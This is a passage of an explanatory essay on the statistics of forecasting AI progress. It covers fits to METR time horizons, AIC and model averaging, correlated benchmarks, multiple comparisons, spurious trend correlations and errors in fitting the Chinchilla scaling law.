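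Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first and then plateaus. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the components add up. Each component stops contributing after its inflection, so the total rate falls step by step to zero. In this simplified version the rate can only fall, whereas METR's trend bent upward around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that bend because its reasoning component enters partway through. But it predicts a plateau whatever the data, because both of its components have ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether another breakthrough will arrive in time.

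### Why the squared errors do not settle it

The paper compares its curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a model's predicted and measured horizons. The last column below shows what each fit minimised or maximised.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | Horizons |
| Two components, logistic | 204 | Individual task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Logarithms of horizons |
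| Two components, spline | 512 | Individual task results |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | Individual task results |

The logistic curve's 27 looks far better than the exponential's 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the logistic curve had an advantage, because it was fitted to minimise the same quantity used to judge it.

Suppose one model has a horizon of 150 minutes and a curve predicts 100, while another has a horizon of 4 minutes and the curve predicts 2. If errors are measured in squared minutes, the first miss counts 625 times as much as the second. If they are measured in squared doublings, the second counts about three times as much as the first. So a curve fitted to minutes will follow the latest models closely, with little effect from the early ones. Fitting to logarithms will spread the errors more evenly.

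In the bottom row of the table, the two-component exponential has more than eight times the error of METR's plain exponential, even though it includes the plain exponential as a limiting case (as γ₂ shrinks towards zero). If the researchers had fitted both curves by minimising squared error in minutes, the more flexible one could not have done worse, so these errors are little evidence of which shape is right.

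Logarithms seem the better choice for METR's data because the measurement errors are roughly a constant factor, not a constant number of minutes. This supports METR's way of fitting, but an S-curve fitted to logarithms might still do well. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that all their fits are in-sample. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not as a refutation of METR. Their conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" but still aims only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

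### Testing the ceiling

The single logistic curve can be tested against later models, because its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizon estimates from that summer as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. These models came out on either side of the curve's inflection date, 6 June 2025, so doubling their horizons puts the ceiling at roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

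When the paper appeared, METR had already published a higher figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. But the confidence interval for that estimate started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so that result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

Later models had much longer horizons, though on a new suite that also gave somewhat higher figures for o3 and GPT-5. Interpolating between those two models on the new suite puts the inflection at about 2 hours 40 minutes and the ceiling at about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, more than twice the ceiling. That result alone doesn't rule out the curve, because its interval starts at about 5 hours and METR's strictest correction lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more, at least three times the ceiling. METR's estimates in that range are unreliable, but they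 would have to be too high by a factor of three for the curve to hold. An analyst could refit the curve with the new models and get a later inflection, but that would be a new forecast.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for slowdowns called too early, because the next model released was far above the predicted path. That criticism is fair for the single logistic curve, but the two-component model has not yet been tested in the same way. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both came out before that date, so their results can't be used to choose between the two-component model and the exponential. If anything, both curves were too low, since a seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes reaches only about four hours by February 2026.

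GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after the curves diverge. Faisal reports that it has a work-week horizon, which would be hard to reconcile with a plateau starting that summer. But that second-hand figure comes from METR's newer tasks, so it cannot yet refute the two-component model.

### A hyperbola with the same mistake

Comparing curves fitted with different losses can also make acceleration look more likely. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, one analyst fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons and reported a much smaller total squared error than for an exponential. When a critic reran the code with q = 2, the errors were 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. The critic noticed that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting the exponential to the raw horizons cut its error to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's.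 The exponential also fit better when the critic fitted both curves to logarithms, and the analyst accepted the correction.

Like the logistic ceiling, the hyperbolas can now be checked against later results. They predicted infinite horizons in November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2 and November 2026 with q = 3. All three dates have passed, and the reported horizons are still finite. A commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes.

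Rejecting these particular curves does not rule out acceleration. The same critic found that a double exponential, whose growth rate grows exponentially, was almost indistinguishable from the ordinary exponential on the existing data. An S-curve had a lower error than either, but it had more parameters.

### The Akaike criterion

A common way to weigh a better fit against extra parameters is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which Epoch AI used to compare one trend line with two. If k is the number of parameters and L is the highest probability the curve can give the observed data (its maximum likelihood), then

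AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

A lower score is better. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in the 1970s that a fitted curve's log-likelihood overstates how well the curve will do on new data from the same source, by about k on average. Subtracting k corrects for that, and the factor of 2 is a convention.

Akaike's result assumes a large sample. For small ones, statisticians add a further penalty:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

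where n is the number of observations. Take 15 models and compare a curve with three parameters to one with five. The total penalty is 8.2 for the first and 16.7 for the second, so the log-likelihood has to rise by about 4.2 to justify the extra parameters. Under the uncorrected AIC, a rise of 2 would be enough. If the errors are normal, a rise of 4.2 means cutting the squared error by about 43%.

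The errors of 27 and 340 can't be used to compare the curves by AIC. The criterion compares each curve's best possible fit to the same data under the same error model, and an exponential can achieve a smaller squared error than 340. Using these errors anyway would imply a rise in log-likelihood of about 19, far more than the 1.9 that the logistic curve's one extra parameter requires, but that result would rest on the same unfair comparison.

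*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses the corrected criterion, AICc, and gets different results depending on the measure. Its author prefers a human-relative horizon, meaning the task length up to which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. AICc favoured an exponential for METR's ordinary 50% horizon but a hyperbola for the human-relative horizon, which doubled every 1.9 months. The hyperbola is partly built into the measure, because the formula divides by the difference between two slopes, the rates at which the AI model's and the humans' success falls with task length. As the slopes converge, the horizon goes to infinity, even if the AI model has improved only slightly.

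The resulting estimate for Opus 4.5 is the title's 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-paid humans would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the estimate falls to 35.9 minutes. The author does not take the larger figure at face value, and warns that the AICc results are sensitive to which models the analyst includes. Cross-validation might be better because it relies on fewer assumptions, but each score would be very noisy with so few models.

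### Why simplicity helps prediction, and when it doesn't

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that Akaike's result explains why scientists are right to value simple theories. All data contain noise, and a flexible family of curves can bend to fit it. Since the noise will be different next time, the best-fitting member of a flexible family tends to predict new data worse than its fit suggests. People had often treated simplicity as a sign of truth without a convincing reason for nature to be simple, and this explanation does not need one.

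On this view, a false family of curves can predict better than a true one. Nobody thinks time horizons can double forever, so the exponential family is false, and some S-shaped family may well be true. But with only 15 noisy points, the exponential could give better predictions over the period those points cover, because estimating a ceiling from them could add more error than it removes. A good AIC score for the exponential is therefore not evidence against a ceiling.

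Akaike's result applies only to new data from the same source, such as a second set of measurements over the same range of dates. Forecasts of 2030 go far outside that range, and a curve that is slightly wrong inside it can be badly wrong beyond it. The penalty for extra parameters is the same however far ahead the forecast is.

Counting parameters also gives no reason to prefer one of two families that have the same number of parameters and fit equally well. The earlier rule of steady doubling until January 2027 followed by a plateau has no more adjustable parameters than steady doubling, because its break date is fixed in advance. Forster and Sober recognised the related problem that an analyst who has seen the data could pick one curve that passes through every point and call it a family with no adjustable parameters. It would get the best possible score, although nobody should expect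 it to predict anything.

### Averaging over curves

When several curves fit about equally well, a forecaster can average their predictions instead of choosing one. One way is to weight each prediction by its curve's Akaike weight, which is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between the curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. A curve with Δ = 2 gets 37% of the weight of the lowest-AIC curve, and one with Δ = 10 gets less than 1%.

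Small differences in fit can therefore produce very unequal weights. If a forecaster weighted the curves in the Bayesian reanalysis by their predictive scores in the same way, a 6-point gap would give the best-scoring curve about 400 times the weight of the worst. The author considers the four effectively tied, so equal weights might be more sensible. Equal weights would put a quarter of the weight on the saturating curve, so the forecast would include roughly a 25% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, which a single average date would hide.

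The average also depends on which curves are included. The post's author calls the quadratic curve a somewhat arbitrary choice and included the saturating one because "well, why not?" Adding a second S-shaped curve and keeping equal weights would raise the probability of a plateau to 40% without any new evidence about AI.

### What background theory adds

Knowledge of what produces a trend can do what curve fitting cannot. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, whose course can be forecast from how fast the disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people can catch it. These facts locate the ceiling before the case numbers begin to bend. (The essay also uses the age of a trend to predict how long it will last, which is a separate argument.)

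For AI, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027 is based on a theory of this kind. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very fast from a small base, but once it is a sizeable share of computing budgets, it can grow only about as fast as those budgets. This forecast can be checked against what companies spend, unlike the inflection dates from the logistic fits.

One explanation for accelerating AI progress is that AI contributes to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an estimated 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the rise, and attributed most of it to AI. But it added that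 much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, a rate that doubles once and then stays constant only gives a steeper exponential. For growth to be faster than exponential, the rate has to keep rising, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. METR found that AI's contribution was growing. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, but a twofold gain in progress suggests that self-reports are a poor measure of the feedback. Naam offers evidence in the other direction. On real tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is only four months of data on one company's tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that benchmark gains carry over fully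 to research.

Another argument for eventual acceleration is that an AI as capable as people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point exceed any exponential. This assumes that people can complete tasks of any length. METR's curve for its human testers, extended far beyond the tasks they tried, implies they have only about a 3% chance of completing a one-month task. That figure is doubtful because the testers may have had weak incentives, but it shows that an AI could match humans on METR's measure without having an infinite horizon.

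Forecasts depend heavily on how much acceleration they assume. METR's January 2026 note says that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. Mother Jones reported that by November the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

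A much simpler model than theirs shows why such a parameter matters. Suppose the first doubling after Claude Opus 4.5 takes four months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take 4(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months, or 4n months if r is 1. Fifteen doublings would bring the horizon to almost 90 working years.

| r | First two doublings | Fifteen doublings | Date reached |
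|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 months | 32 months | July 2028 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 months | 60 months | November 2030 |
| 1.1 | 8.4 months | 127 months | June 2036 |
| 1.2 | 8.8 months | 288 months | November 2049 |

With r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in March 2029, whereas with r at 1.2 it doesn't reach 90 years until late 2049. After two doublings, the two cases are only about five weeks apart, and METR's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish them.

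## Many benchmarks rising together

When a single trend can't settle how fast AI is improving, forecasters often look to other measures for support. For example, Google's announcement of its Gemini 3 model included a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model had the best score, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. So many simultaneous gains can suggest that AI has sped up in general and will keep its new pace, but how strongly they support this conclusion depends on how many separate pieces of evidence they provide.

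### Consilience

The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases in which a theory drawn from one class of facts also explains a different class. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained both the motions of the planets and the tides. Whewell thought no accident could produce such agreement.

Agreement between measurements can be just as convincing. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of calculating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods used phenomena as different as the jitter of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet the answers were all around 6 or 7 × 10²³. A mistake in the theory of jittering grains would not have affected the count from radioactive decay, so it was hard to believe that all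 the methods were wrong by the same amount.

Sarma and colleagues similarly write that trends in AI computing power, benchmark saturation and time horizons can corroborate one another, and that confidence should increase when they converge. They also note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The median date in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and the forecast on the site Metaculus from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

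This reasoning is sound if the measures would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three trends has a 20% chance of being an artefact. If the causes of error are independent, the chance that all three are artefacts is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a single error would affect all three, the chance is still 20%.

### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a general rule for coincidences. If several actors in a company fall ill on the same evening, we suspect that they ate the same bad food. More formally, suppose events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, so that

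P(A and B) > P(A) · P(B),

and neither causes the other. Reichenbach held that there is then a common cause C that "screens off" the correlation, which means that

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C),

and likewise when C is absent. Once we know whether the actors ate the bad food, one actor's illness tells us nothing more about another's.

Scores on different AI benchmarks may rise together for several reasons. The most obvious is that the same model is tested on all of them, so one strong release raises many scores at once. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet and optimise them for known benchmarks, and that benchmark designers know what current models can do. Each model is also meant to improve on the last, so later models tend to score higher on every benchmark.

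A real gain in general ability would raise many benchmark scores together, so finding a common cause doesn't refute the forecaster. But she has to show that the cause is a gain in general ability, and not something that would raise the scores without one.

Some of the agreement between the surveys and prediction markets that Sarma and colleagues compare also comes from reacting to the same news. They report that markets often move to earlier dates after major model releases, and the experts who answer surveys hear about those releases too. Data on computing power are more independent, because analysts can estimate them from chips and spending without using any benchmark.

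A measurement error shared across benchmarks would be more serious. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, and in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis describes a shared error that could have made steady progress look like an acceleration on both. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out that year. By the index's own estimates, scores on benchmarks released since then rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. At about the same time, the best models finished most of METR's shortest tasks, which are single software actions, and began solving longer ones. A longer task resembles a chain of short actions, so all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates gains in the reliability of each action.

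Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, which should correct for steeper tests if all benchmarks have curves of the same S-shaped form. The less steep WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation predicts, but its record was too short to reveal acceleration reliably.

The effect of training for particular benchmarks is easier to test. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability twice, once from benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps nearly as large. This is some evidence against widespread gaming of particular tests, but a company that trains its models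 heavily on mathematics would also raise their scores on mathematics benchmarks it never reports.

### The effective number of series

The effective number of series is the number of independent series that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones. Suppose that n benchmarks each give an estimate of the same growth rate. Each estimate has variance v, and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n estimates then has variance

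v · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Average correlation | 5 benchmarks count as | 20 benchmarks count as | 100 benchmarks count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Twenty benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.7, about as much as 1.4. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the effective number of independent benchmarks cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation.

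Measured correlations between benchmarks are high. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as between two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 across categories. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks. With these figures, the formula would make Epoch's 15 benchmarks equivalent to 1.3 independent ones and Zhu's twelve equivalent to 1.2.

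But these are correlations between scores, and the formula requires correlations between errors in growth rates. Scores can be highly correlated just because the models come from different years. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain why METR's time horizons correlate so strongly with other measures. In an earlier analysis by Kearns, which Zhu describes, removing the effect of model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, twenty benchmarks would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

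The right correlation also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Write a new model's gain on benchmark i as

gain on benchmark i = G + eᵢ,

where G is the model's overall improvement and eᵢ is specific to that benchmark. If the eᵢ are mostly independent, averaging many benchmarks gives a good estimate of G, so nineteen records are strong evidence that Gemini 3 was a broad improvement. But a forecast of later models also depends on how much G varies from one release to the next. Testing the same model on more benchmarks provides no information about that. For predicting whether the faster pace will last, a single release is close to one observation, however many records it sets.

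Dropping some benchmarks and recalculating doesn't solve this problem. When Ho and colleagues did this with 100 random selections, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but the remaining benchmarks test the same models and could share the same errors. Their method also counts some evidence twice. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about double the weight, even though the models had answered no new questions.

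### What a common factor shows

Ho and colleagues estimate a single capability number for each AI model. On average, this number explains 71% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Other researchers have looked for a common factor directly, by finding the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models.

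| Analysis | Benchmarks | Models | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those released since 2023 | those with at least 8 scores | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | 156 | 75% |
| Zhu | 12 | 96 configurations | 79% |
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 | 90% |

The two middle results are less independent than they seem, because *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Zhu's 96 configurations also include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

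Zhu's results allow a rough version of Reichenbach's screening-off test. If release date accounted for the whole correlation, scores on different benchmarks would be uncorrelated among models of the same age. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. So even after allowing for age, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This may be partly because larger models, and models given more time to reason, do better on most tests than others released at the same time.

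A single factor also misses some differences between models. When Zhu predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others, three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, but not with methods based on decision trees. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one involving images, than their overall capability predicted. Epoch AI identified a similar pattern, a second factor it named "Claudiness", which combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics.

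The common factor may also have become weaker. Krakauer found that, on four older benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 on. The later group has only four models, and strong models already scored near the maximum on several of these tests. This saturation alone could lower the correlations, so the drop is weak evidence that AI progress has become less general.

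Epoch AI describes two explanations for a strong common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they pay to do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a deep world progress should extend to tasks nobody trained for, while in a contingent world broad progress should last only as long as companies keep paying for it.

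Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that explanation. A new benchmark of some unusual skill would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what companies have trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

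If one common factor perfectly explained scores across benchmarks, models strong on one benchmark would be strong on the others. This could remain true if the factor grew faster, stopped growing or fell, so it would not show that growth will continue.

### Multiple comparisons

An analyst who tests many series is likely to find a striking result by chance. Testing twenty independent benchmarks at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as testing twenty independent break dates. This applies to claimed slowdowns as well as accelerations.

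Analysts usually have many possible analyses to choose from. For example, twenty benchmarks, four starting dates and three forms of curve allow 20 × 4 × 3 = 240. If nothing has changed, about 12 of these will look significant at the 5% level. Someone who reports only the best result may not mean to mislead anyone or have run all 240 analyses, because choosing what to plot after seeing the data is enough to cause the problem.

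When benchmarks are correlated, false alarms tend to occur together. Suppose we test twenty benchmarks for an acceleration, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the test results are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 24%, compared with 64% if the tests were independent. But the chance of ten or more at once rises from about one in 90 million to about 3%. It is therefore much less surprising for half the benchmarks to seem to accelerate in the same season by coincidence if they are correlated.

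The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 240 tests, the p-value must be below 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The estimate must therefore be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The correction is valid for correlated tests but stricter than necessary, so it can hide real changes.

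In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method than Bonferroni's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts every result up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest p-values from twenty benchmarks are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0025, so only the first result passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three pass.

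No correction works unless the analyst counts every analysis she might have reported. Choosing the tests in advance is safer. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One prediction was that removing the effect of release date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points. The share fell by 14.9 points and Zhu reported a failure, but an analyst who chose the threshold afterwards could easily have picked 14 and reported a success.

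### Which trends get published

Even when each analyst tests only one trend, readers can see a biased set of trends. If twenty people plot AI progress in different ways and only the one who gets a straight line publishes it, the line looks more impressive than it should. Companies also choose which benchmarks to include in their announcements. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do poorly get more attention. Those benchmarks have the most room for rapid gains. Someone looking for a slowdown can choose a saturated benchmark instead.

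Some readers suspected that METR's trend was a result of this type of selection. Many people may have looked for a pattern in AI progress, and METR's was the one that happened to look neat. It seemed odd that the time horizon had doubled at a steady rate when the models had improved for different reasons, including larger training runs, human feedback and longer reasoning, and AI companies had become much richer over the period.

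One reply is that a rising line is not surprising, because the date is a proxy for several inputs that have all grown, such as computing power, data and research effort. The line is also less regular than it looks, since growth was faster in 2024 than before.

METR later found similar exponential trends in areas outside software. This is the better reply to the worry that the original trend was a chance pattern picked out from many, because if it were, we would have had no reason to expect the same pattern in new areas.

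These replications make selection a poor explanation for the rise in time horizons, but they are weaker evidence that the exponential shape of the rise reflects something about AI. They come from the same organisation and rely on less robust data. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also suggests a common cause for the shape. If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, steady improvement would produce exponentially growing time horizons in every area.

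### Correlations between unrelated trends

Two series that both rise over time can be strongly correlated even if they have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober used this as an objection to Reichenbach's rule. His example was the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain, which have both risen over the centuries but could have done so for entirely separate reasons.

The British statistician Udny Yule called such cases "nonsense-correlations" in 1926. In one of his examples, the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95.

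In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated the problem with random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They generated pairs of unrelated walks with 50 values each and used one to predict the other. A standard test that should give false alarms 5% of the time found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated walks to predict a sixth, the test found one 96% of the time. The test fails because it assumes that successive errors are independent, but a random walk that is above its average at one step will probably still be above it at the next.

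A steady upward trend has a similar effect. If two series have nothing in common except that both change with time, the correlation between them is

r_xy = r_xt · r_yt,

where r_xt and r_yt are their correlations with the date. If the date explains 80% of the variance in each of two rising series, their correlation is 0.8.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, explained 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues caution that high correlations are easy to get with so few models. The 97% was also picked as the highest of 18 results, one for each benchmark with enough data, and the median was 62%. Capability scores, FrontierMath scores and time horizons all rise with time, so some correlation between them is expected.

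One simple check is differencing, which means comparing changes in the series instead of their levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the false-alarm rate fell to between 2% and 10%. AI models come out at irregular intervals, so it makes sense to divide each change by the time between releases. The table shows the results for the capability scores from Ho and colleagues and for METR's January 2026 time horizons.

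| From | To | Capability units per year | Doublings of the time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 2.7 |

Both measures rose fastest between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. A constant upward trend in each measure would not produce this agreement, so the agreement is better evidence of a real connection than the correlation between their levels. But there are only three intervals, and the fastest lasted 51 days. Differencing also doesn't remove the effect of using the same models for both measures. If o3 was unusually strong for its release date, both measures would jump when it came out, even if the pace of progress had not changed.

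Differencing can also hide a real connection, because measurement errors can be larger than the progress between two closely spaced releases. Uncorrelated changes over a few months are therefore only weak evidence that two benchmarks measure different things.

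## Scaling laws fitted to small experiments

Trends across released models combine the effects of many changes, because companies alter model size, training data and training methods at the same time. In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the method fixed and vary only size and data. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model would do. A forecaster cannot get this kind of evidence from METR's trend line, but predictions from the formula can still be wrong.

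### The formula and how researchers fit it

The most widely used formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's loss on text it did not train on. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E, as before, is the loss that would always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

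One fit, described below, has E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size and data terms are each about 0.08, so the predicted loss is 1.97. Doubling the parameters would shrink the size term by about a fifth.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model has to train on less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and minimising L gives the best model size:

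N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

The best amount of data grows as C^(1 − a). If a is 0.5, the model and its data should grow at the same rate.

Researchers usually estimate the five constants by minimising the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They square small gaps but count large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. No simple equation gives the best constants, so a computer starts from thousands of guesses, adjusts each one until the fit stops improving, and keeps the best result. The researchers then put a larger N and D into the formula to predict the loss.

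The formula cannot be right everywhere. As the amount of training data, D, approaches zero, the predicted loss becomes infinite, but a model that has learned nothing still has a finite loss. The formula also predicts that, with D fixed, loss always falls as the model grows, although a huge model can memorise a small training text and do worse on new ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that runs with only five tokens per parameter already deviated from the trend.

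### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.73. By that estimate, a company with ten times as much computing power should make its model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and put the exponent at about 0.5, so that the same increase in computing power should make both parameters and data about 3.2 times as large. They then built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

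According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), companies under-trained early language models because they followed the 2020 scaling law.

The disagreement came from a difference in method, so more runs of the same kind would not have settled it. Porian and colleagues traced it in 2024 to choices such as whether to count a model's embeddings as parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune the training settings separately for each model size. These choices matter most for small models. For example, embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the fitted curve. An error in METR's human times has the same effect if it affects only short tasks.

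In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, but the results depended heavily on tuning. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, the researchers could not see a law. With 64 they could see one, but it predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

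Small models are harder to tune. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tune the smallest models least well, which makes the benefit of size look larger than it is.

The finding that counting hardly matters doesn't necessarily contradict Porian's explanation. Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and changing the exponents can greatly change the recommended split between model size and data while barely affecting the predicted loss.

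### An interval that would have needed 600,000 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways. One of them, fitting the formula above, gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for a few hundred training runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the DeepMind team's fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computing power from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. Their own fit, quoted earlier, put a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. The 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the published one. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000.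 The DeepMind team had probably run fewer than 500.

One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the team's program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to a resampled version of the data. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the estimates came out almost identical and seemed very precise.

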